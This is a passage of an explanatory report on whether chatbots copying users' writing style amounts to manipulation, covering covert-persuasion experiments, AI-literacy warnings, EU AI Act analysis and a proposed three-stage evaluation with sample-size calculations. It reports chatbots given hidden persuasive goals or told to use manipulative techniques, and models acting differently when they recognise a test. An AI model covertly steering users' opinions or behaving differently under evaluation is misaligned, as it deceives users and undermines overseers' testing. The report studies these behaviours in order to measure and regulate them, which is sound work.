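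### Whether people notice the aim

A user might not notice any copying and still sense that a chatbot has an agenda. The best evidence on this comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups.

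For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation, such as when someone asked about jobs or the economy. The other two groups used an ordinary version of the chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

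People in the covert group rated the chatbot as trying to persuade them slightly more than ordinary users did, by 0.13 standard deviations. The open conversation raised the same rating by 1.55 standard deviations compared with a chat about autumn. So a few people probably noticed that the covert chatbot was trying to persuade them, but most did not.

The covert group trusted the chatbot as much as other users did and sent about as many messages. However, they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, which suggests that a company using this kind of persuasion would lose a little customer loyalty. They knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, so ordinary customers might notice even less.

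Style matching would probably hide a chatbot's aim even better, because a chatbot has to bring up basic income to argue about it but can copy a user's pronoun use in a conversation about anything.

### Whether hidden influence is stronger

The results of Velez and colleagues are evidence against the idea that influence people can't see must be stronger because they resist influence they can see. That idea is part of the reason people worry about unnoticed matching.

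| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Increase in "trying to persuade" ratings (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Increase in "biased" ratings (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Typical number of words about basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

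The covert chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income and did so in only 3.4% of conversations. Forty percent of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it. But this low exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received a covert argument was only about 0.07 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most opportunities to raise the subject received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

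A few sentences in passing are a weak form of argument, and the slant had more effect when the whole conversation was about the subject. Earlier in the study, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which for some of them had a similar hidden instruction to present social media favorably. Compared with a balanced version, this moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight weeks on basic income.

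The experiment doesn't show that hiding an aim makes an argument weaker, because the covert and open arguments also differed in length and focus. The researchers measured the effect of the open argument immediately, but some of the covert ones were weeks old by then. A fairer test would use the same argument and change only whether people know about the aim.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, came close to this. They had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that argued against their views, and warned some of them beforehand that language models can be instructed to persuade. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half.

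Concealing a chatbot's aim probably makes a given argument more persuasive. But to keep its aim hidden, the chatbot has to argue so briefly and so rarely that it loses far more persuasive effect than it gains.

Style matching partly escapes this trade-off because it can be present in every message. But it contains no argument, so it can only make other content more persuasive. As an illustration, if matching made any argument a tenth more effective, the open conversation would shift support by about 23 points instead of 21, and the covert campaign by 1.1 points instead of 1. A company using style matching to change minds would still need to show people its arguments.

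### Whether warnings and training protect people

Orchinik and Rand used a warning only a few sentences long. It said that language models can sound confident while presenting one side of an issue, and that they may have motives besides giving accurate information. Without the warning, opinions moved about 8 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position.

Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for gave no detectable extra protection. The warning also did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. But participants read the warning just before the conversation, and users who saw it every day might soon stop reading it.

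A longer lesson may also help. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had 274 Americans either watch a video about the history of AI or play the part of a language model in training. The players predicted the next word, imitated model answers, and chose between replies as a reward system would. They also saw how models use emotional appeals and personalisation to persuade. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no good reason, or recommended a hotel.

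Overall, the role-players had lower odds than the video group of doing what the chatbot wanted (odds ratio 0.58). For example, if half of the video group had complied, about 37% of the role-players would have. The plausible range for the odds ratio is 0.35 to 0.96, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing.

The lesson seems to have made people more discerning rather than more suspicious. Among those who paid, the role-players gave more to the charity than the video group ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the scam ($43.18 compared with $60.82). These differences may not hold up, because they exclude people who paid nothing.

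Other warnings have failed. Fan and colleagues cite studies in which messages stayed persuasive even when labeled as AI-written or possibly biased. Rahman and colleagues describe experiments in which people wrote with an AI system that favored one side of a debate. The participants' opinions shifted towards that side, most of them didn't realize it, and warnings did not help.

Perhaps warnings work best when people have a claim to question. Someone warned that a chatbot may be one-sided can ask what it left out. It is harder to question a phrase the system has suggested for one's own essay, and harder still to question how often a reply uses "the". Nobody seems to have tested a warning about style matching. Letting users choose a fixed style might protect them better, because they would not have to resist an effect they can't see.

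### Courtesy or manipulation

When people match each other's style, hardly anyone calls it manipulation. A doctor who says "tummy" to a patient who has just said it is being considerate. A chatbot has to write in some style, and a fixed, formal one favors people who write formally and makes everyone else work harder. McMahon's debaters found the matching chatbot easier to understand and less tiring, although those results may be due to chance.

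If matching persuades people by helping them follow an argument, it doesn't bypass their judgment, because the argument is still what persuades them. A rule against matching would mainly hurt people who struggle with formal prose, and no experiment with a text chatbot has found the effect on opinions that the rule would be meant to prevent.

Critics can accept that clear writing is good and still object to style matching that doesn't make writing clearer. For example, how often a chatbot says "I" has no bearing on whether a heat pump is worth buying. If it makes someone more likely to buy one, it has influenced them without giving them a reason, and they can't weigh it or argue against it because they don't notice it.

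The comparison with human courtesy is also flawed. When a friend picks up someone's phrases, it often means the friend likes that person and is paying attention. Hale and Hamilton note that researchers have called mimicry an "honest signal" for similar reasons. A chatbot picks up phrases whether or not anybody cares about the user, so the user may mistake this for a sign of goodwill.

A waitress who repeats orders affects one table at a time, while a company can test different styles on millions of customers and keep whichever sells most. The Psychologist reported that Bailenson and Yee, after their 2005 experiment, predicted that digital agents might copy people "as subtly or as obviously as they are programmed to do". Even a tiny effect could add up across millions of people, and Velez and colleagues likewise say their covert chatbot's small effect could matter in a close election.

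When a 12-year-old asks an AI tutor "why do u flip the 2nd fraction" and it answers in short, plain sentences, the critics' objections carry little weight, because the pupil wants to understand, the wording helps, and the tutor could explain what it was doing without spoiling the benefit. The answer might still be bad teaching, which is a separate problem, since a pupil who writes "u" may be quite able to learn the word "reciprocal". Manipulation would become a concern if the tutor used the same friendly style to recommend a paid course.

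A customer might ask a shop's sales chatbot "yo is this laptop any good for gaming" and get the reply "yo this thing is a beast". Human sales staff talk like this too, and the customer can see the slang and knows that the shop wants to sell laptops. If the chatbot also describes the graphics card accurately, the customer has the facts they need.

When a shop's chatbot copies a customer's slang, the purpose is to make the chatbot seem like a friend, since the customer would have understood ordinary English just as well. The shop probably wouldn't want to tell customers that it copies their slang to increase sales.

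Whether matching is manipulative depends on its purpose as well as on whether it would still work if the user knew about it. The tutor's matching would still work, and the sales agent's probably wouldn't. That test is too strict on its own, because ordinary arguments also lost about half their persuasive effect when Orchinik and Rand warned people about them. Matching that helps users do what they came to do is courtesy, but a company that secretly tunes a chatbot's style to make people buy more is attempting manipulation, even if the attempt mostly fails.

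### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans supplying or using AI that relies on "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only if these techniques have the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The techniques must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause someone "significant harm".

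The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out in *Prohibited practices*, and authorities have to judge each case separately. The Commission lists four conditions, all of which must hold for the ban to apply.

| Condition | Whether style matching would meet it |
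|---|---|
| Somebody supplies or uses an AI system | Yes |
| The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Possibly, if a company tunes the matching to influence people. Probably not, if it is a by-product of training |
| The technique materially distorts people's behavior, or aims to | Probably not, on current evidence |
| The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be | Only if the chatbot steers people towards something seriously harmful |

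Matching function words fits part of the Commission's account of subliminal techniques, which can influence people without their being aware of the influence or how it works. But most of the Commission's examples are things people can't consciously perceive, such as very briefly flashed images, whereas a chatbot user can see the function words on the screen. Matched slang is even easier to notice, but that would not automatically make it legal, because the ban can also cover techniques that people recognize but can't resist.

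Manipulation can count even if the company doesn't intend it. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. But it excludes incidental manipulative behavior, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The matching that chatbots do by default would probably fall under this exception, if it counts as manipulative at all.

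The required effect on behavior is a bigger obstacle. The Commission expects a substantial impact and a causal link that is plausible given existing scientific knowledge. Researchers have not yet shown that style matching by a text chatbot changes people's decisions even slightly.

The harm must also be serious, whether it is physical, psychological or financial. The Commission says a humanlike companion chatbot can make itself more appealing and keep users more engaged without breaking the ban, as long as it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A chatbot that sold fraudulent investments in its victims' slang could well be illegal, but mainly because of the fraud.

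The tutor would not count as manipulative. In one of the Commission's examples, a system uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language, and this is not manipulative if the system does so openly and with their consent.

Consumer law poses a greater legal risk for the sales agent because it has no threshold of significant harm. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, authorities don't need to prove that a misleading or aggressive practice changed what anyone bought, only that it is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. They would still have to explain why copying a customer's slang is unfair and why it is likely to sell more laptops.

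## How an evaluation could measure the effect

AI developers and governments already test how persuasive chatbots are, but none of their published tests seems to measure style matching. They could measure it with methods they already use. A good evaluation would measure how much a model adapts its style to its users, test in a randomised trial whether this changes what people think or do, and then check whether people notice the matching. To detect a 1-point effect on opinions, the trial would need about 3,500 people in each group, far more than in any direct test so far.

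### What existing tests measure

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models, including harmful manipulation. The code doesn't specifically require a test of style matching, and OpenAI's response suggests companies have a lot of freedom in how they assess manipulation.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's main system for managing severe risks from its models. It said it would rely instead on its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets the EU code and a Californian law, again covers manipulation. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no risk levels for it, although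 it does for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

An unnamed outside safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Monitoring after release may well be the best way to catch a government running fake accounts, but it would probably miss style matching, which a chatbot can do in every conversation without anyone misusing it. OpenAI does test for some related problems before release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes a test of how the model handles emotional reliance among users under 18.

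*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind, describes a much more detailed test of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence their views on public policy, investments or food supplements. In one version, the researchers gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In another, they also told it to use manipulative techniques. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

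The researchers then used another language model to look for eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, but style matching was not one of them. They also couldn't have isolated its effect by comparing the groups, because the model could match its users' style in both versions and the cards differed from a conversation in many other ways.

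*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional fundraisers and ordinary people in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their opinions before and after, and said how much they had enjoyed the conversation and whether they had felt understood. The researchers also counted words that express certainty or doubt, but the main results do not report how closely the AI matched each person's style.

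The institute does not share its transcripts with outsiders, but it could calculate this from them and publish the scores. Doing so would require few resources, but it would show only whether matching and persuasion tend to occur together, not whether one causes the other.

In a persuasion test Anthropic published in 2024, people read finished arguments, so the model had no conversation to adapt to. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would comply with requests to argue for things like radicalization. GPT and Claude models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. This test measures whether models attempt persuasion, but not whether they succeed or how they adapt to the reader.

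### Stage one: measuring adaptation without people

Researchers can start by writing a few hundred ordinary requests, each in several styles but with the same content. One version might be "hey so are heat pumps super loud or what" and another "Could you tell me whether heat pumps are noisy?" If the model replies more casually to the first, the topic can't explain it, because both ask the same thing.

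Researchers would compare each reply with a reply to the same request written in a different style, rather than with random lines, the baseline Blevins and colleagues used. This avoids the main problem with studies of real conversations, in which answering the question can look like matching. Researchers would need several replies to each version, because a model's wording varies even when the request doesn't.

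Evaluators would also run the model with an instruction to keep one fixed style. This baseline shows how much the model still adapts when told not to. Then they would repeat the test with a persuasive goal, such as getting the user to buy a heat pump, but without telling the model to match anyone's style. DeepMind's version with only a hidden goal is a good template.

A persuasive goal could make a model chattier with everybody, which could be mistaken for style matching. The table gives invented figures for personal pronouns as a share of the words in the reply.

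| Instruction to the model | Casual request | Formal request | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed style | 6% | 6% | 0 points |
| Answer normally | 9% | 6% | 3 points |
| Persuade the user | 12% | 9% | 3 points |

The model uses more pronouns when it is trying to persuade, but it doesn't match users' style more closely, because the gap between its replies to casual and formal users stays the same. If the last row were 12% and 6%, the gap would have doubled, and the model would be matching users' style more when trying to persuade.

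The LSM and coordination scores cover only function words, so researchers should also measure slang, punctuation and message length. They should test the finished product as well as the underlying model, because a hidden instruction or a saved preference can change how much a chatbot matches a user's style. The test requests should look like real ones, because a model that recognizes a test of matching might behave differently. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can show.

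Stage one can't show whether style matching makes a model more persuasive. DeepMind found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of replies when it told the model to use them and in 8.8% when it gave the model only a goal. But the two versions of the model often changed people's beliefs and behavior to about the same extent. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. If such obvious techniques don't reliably make a model more persuasive, we can't assume that copying someone's pronouns does.

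### Stage two: a randomised trial

In the second stage, participants would rate their opinion on an issue and write a paragraph explaining it, which would give the researchers a sample of their style. They would then talk to a chatbot that argued the other side. The researchers would randomly assign them to a matched arm, where the chatbot copied their style; a neutral arm, where it kept an ordinary fixed style; or a mismatched arm, where it wrote differently from them.

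The comparison between the matched and neutral arms matters most. If opinions move by 8 points in both of these arms and by 6 in the mismatched arm, the mismatched chatbot has probably just annoyed people, as the motionless confederates did in the mimicry experiments.

To keep the arguments the same, one model could draft each reply in plain English and a second could rewrite it in the assigned style without adding or removing any claims. The second model should also rewrite the neutral replies. Otherwise, the other two arms might differ from the neutral one just because their replies had been edited.

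Rewriting can still make an argument less clear, especially if the participant's own writing is muddled. A partial solution is to pair people in the mismatched arm who write differently, and have the chatbot use each person's style with the other. The matched and mismatched arms would then contain the same mix of clear and muddled styles, and would differ only in whether people received their own style or someone else's. Researchers should also ask everyone which arguments the chatbot made, to see whether participants in one arm understood more than those in another.

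#### Checking that content and length stayed equal

Small differences in content could easily hide the effect of style. In the earlier British experiments, persuasion rose by an estimated 0.30 points per factual claim. If a matched chatbot made three fewer claims than the neutral one, that difference might hide a benefit from matching of nearly a point.

Researchers could compare one-sentence summaries of the arguments, as Argyle and colleagues did, but these would not show whether a statistic was missing from an argument. Researchers should also count the claims in each argument, and have people rate how convincing each summary is without knowing which arm of the study it came from.

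Length also matters a lot. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to the speed and message length of human debaters, its average reply fell from 294 words to 55, and it became 4.2 points less persuasive. They found that models followed instructions about length only loosely, so they adjusted the target every day:

next target = (desired average − share collected × average so far) / (1 − share collected)

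Suppose the desired average is 150 words, and replies have averaged 170 words over the first 40% of the data. The next target is (150 − 0.4 × 170) / 0.6, or about 137 words. This brings the averages together without forcing every reply to be the same length. However, the trial then can't test whether matching the length of a user's messages is persuasive, which would need a separate experiment.

#### Measuring liking, trust, opinions and actions separately

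Participants would rate their opinion again after the conversation, preferably by answering several questions, as in the British institute's studies. They would then get a chance to act, and finally rate how much they liked and trusted the chatbot. Asking about the chatbot first might make them think about its manner and change how they behaved.

The action should require people to give something up. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any amount of it to Save the Children. Everyone had the same choice, which makes the result easy to interpret. In DeepMind's policy test, the petition that people could sign always agreed with their final opinion. This is realistic, since people rarely sign petitions they disagree with, but the result mixes willingness to act with change of opinion.

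### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each arm depends on how much opinions vary and on the smallest difference worth finding:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 9,800 people per arm. Detecting a 3-point difference takes a ninth as many, or about 1,090.

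Researchers can reduce these sample sizes considerably by adjusting for people's opinions before the conversation, which account for most of the variation in their final answers. If the starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, the study needs only 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, times as many people. That is about 3,500 people per arm to detect a 1-point difference and 390 to detect a 3-point one.

The table shows the smallest difference that trials of various sizes would have an 80% chance of detecting under these assumptions.

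| People per arm | Ignoring starting opinions | Using starting opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 11.1 points | 6.6 points |
| 300 | 5.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 1,090 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 3,500 | 1.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 9,800 | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |

The direct tests so far were small, which puts them near the top of the table or outside it. McMahon had 20 debaters, each of whom tried both chatbots. Brandt and Wang had about 81 people for each style and did not measure opinions. But the full trial is feasible. Three arms of 3,500 people would require 10,500 in total, slightly more than DeepMind recruited, and the earlier British experiments had 76,977.

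The correlation between starting and final answers may be higher than 0.8. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could detect differences of roughly 1.5 to 2 points with only about 300 people in each of six groups. Their participants' answers must have varied less than assumed in the table, or the starting answers must have predicted the final ones better. With a correlation of 0.9, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 1,900 people per arm.

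Researchers could also save money by having each person talk to the chatbot several times. Hackenburg and colleagues got their 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. But anyone who talks to both a matched and a mismatched chatbot is more likely to notice the difference, so each person should stay in one arm of the experiment.

Detecting an effect on actions takes more people than detecting one on opinions. If half of the neutral arm donates, detecting a rise to 53% would take about 4,350 people per arm, and there is usually no earlier donation to adjust for. Effects on liking are easier to detect. With 3,500 people per arm, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations, well below the quarter of a standard deviation that seems to be the most liking a person gains by copying someone's movements.

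### Stage three: testing whether people notice

The same participants could then answer questions about the chatbot's style, starting with a general one about whether anything stood out, because asking directly about copying would give the answer away. They would then rate how similar the chatbot's writing was to their own.

Finally, researchers could show participants two replies to one of their own messages, one matched and one neutral, and ask which was written to sound like them. People who can't tell will guess right half the time. If 60% choose correctly, about 20% can tell, and half of the other 80% guessed right. This test may overestimate how many people noticed the matching during the conversation, because some may spot it only when asked to look for it.

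To test whether people notice the effect as well as the matching, researchers would ask everyone how much the chatbot had influenced them. If opinions moved further in the matched arm than in the neutral arm, but people in the matched arm reported no more influence, they were probably unaware of the extra effect. The main analysis should include people who noticed the copying, whom many mimicry studies exclude.

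A further experiment could test whether the effect persists after disclosure by telling half of the participants in advance that the chatbot might copy their style. This would be expensive. If matching adds 1 point and the warning halves that, detecting the change would take about 113,000 people, even after adjusting for their starting opinions. If matching adds 3 points and the warning again halves the effect, it would take about 12,500. The experiment is therefore worth running only if stage two finds a large effect.

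### Why simulated users are not enough

Language models could stand in for human participants at a fraction of the cost. For *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis from Eindhoven University of Technology, Roy (2025) gave nine open models invented personas and had them try to persuade one another. The persuader's persona was 0%, 50% or 90% similar to its target's. Roy acknowledges that real participants would have been ideal, but time and money were short.

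Roy measured persuasion by comparing the model's spread of answers before and after the argument. The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the answers stay the same and rises as they change. But it doesn't show the direction of the change, so a model that became more hostile to the argument could score as highly as one that accepted it.

Another, more basic reason to doubt that simulations can measure the effect of matching is that language models tend to continue text in its existing style. A simulated user may therefore agree with a message in its own style only because agreement is a more natural continuation. People might respond to similarity too, but for different reasons and by a different amount. Roy also found that some models were much easier to persuade than others, so the measured effect would depend on which model simulated the users.

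Simulated users can even mislead us about how the persuader behaves. DeepMind found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated people than with real ones, probably because the two behaved differently in conversation. Simulations can't measure how much real people change their minds, but they are useful for rehearsing a trial. For example, a rehearsal could show that the matched and mismatched chatbots hardly differ in their use of function words, which McMahon's trial found only after people had taken part.

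### From one conversation to months of use

A short trial might miss an effect that builds slowly, such as growing trust in a chatbot that always sounds familiar, or find one that soon disappears. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after they talked to an AI system, and the change in their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a 1-point effect of matching faded by the same proportion, only about 0.15 points would remain, and detecting that would require more than 150,000 people per arm.

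In a longer trial, Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks. Their estimate of the covert chatbot's effect had a standard error of 0.018 standard deviations. Assuming the same standard deviation of 25 points, a trial with that precision would fail to detect a true effect of 1 point about four times in ten.

Since matching contains no argument, a long trial of it would also need a persuasive conversation. For eight weeks, half of the users would have a chatbot that matched their style and half would have one that didn't. Everyone would then have one openly persuasive conversation, again with or without matching. This would show whether matching works immediately, whether months of it make people more receptive to a later argument, or both. Velez and colleagues found that average trust in their chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 in the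 first four weeks, so matching could speed up or slow down this early growth in trust.

Results from even a long trial in one country might not apply elsewhere. DeepMind found significant differences in how people responded in 22 of 24 comparisons of India with Britain and the United States. Style matching may also work differently in languages such as French or Hindi, where speakers have to choose between formal and informal words for "you".

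### When a developer should act

One point is a reasonable threshold for concern, though this is a judgment. It is about twice what personalisation added in the earlier British experiments, and a little under half of what a model gained from focusing on facts. A lower threshold would make sense for a chatbot that gives medical advice or discusses elections with millions of people.

Researchers should look at the full range of plausible effects, not only at whether the effect is statistically significant. With 3,500 people per arm, that range would extend about 0.7 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.2 would therefore rule out a 1-point benefit, while an estimate of 0.6 would be inconclusive.

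| Result of the trial | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Matching adds at least 1 point, and people understood the arguments equally well | Use a fixed style for selling, campaigning and high-stakes advice, and tell users when the chatbot adapts to them |
| Matching adds at least 1 point, but people also understood more | Keep it for teaching and explaining, and find out how much of the effect comes from clarity |
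| People donate more, but their opinions don't change | Use a fixed style when asking for money or other commitments |
| People like or trust the chatbot more, but don't think or act differently | Run a longer trial |
| The matched and neutral chatbots do equally well, and the mismatched one does worse | Leave matching alone |
| The plausible range rules out a 1-point benefit | Leave matching alone, and repeat the test when a new model matches much more |

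The first and third results would be more serious if people couldn't tell that the chatbot was copying their style, since they wouldn't be able to allow for it. But a developer shouldn't ignore a large effect just because some users noticed the matching.

The results of stage one could also justify changing the model before any trial. If a model matches its users noticeably more when it has something to sell, the developer should find out which part of the training caused this and try to remove it. The extra matching may be harmless, but users gain nothing from it, and fixing it would probably cost less than recruiting 10,500 people to measure its effect.
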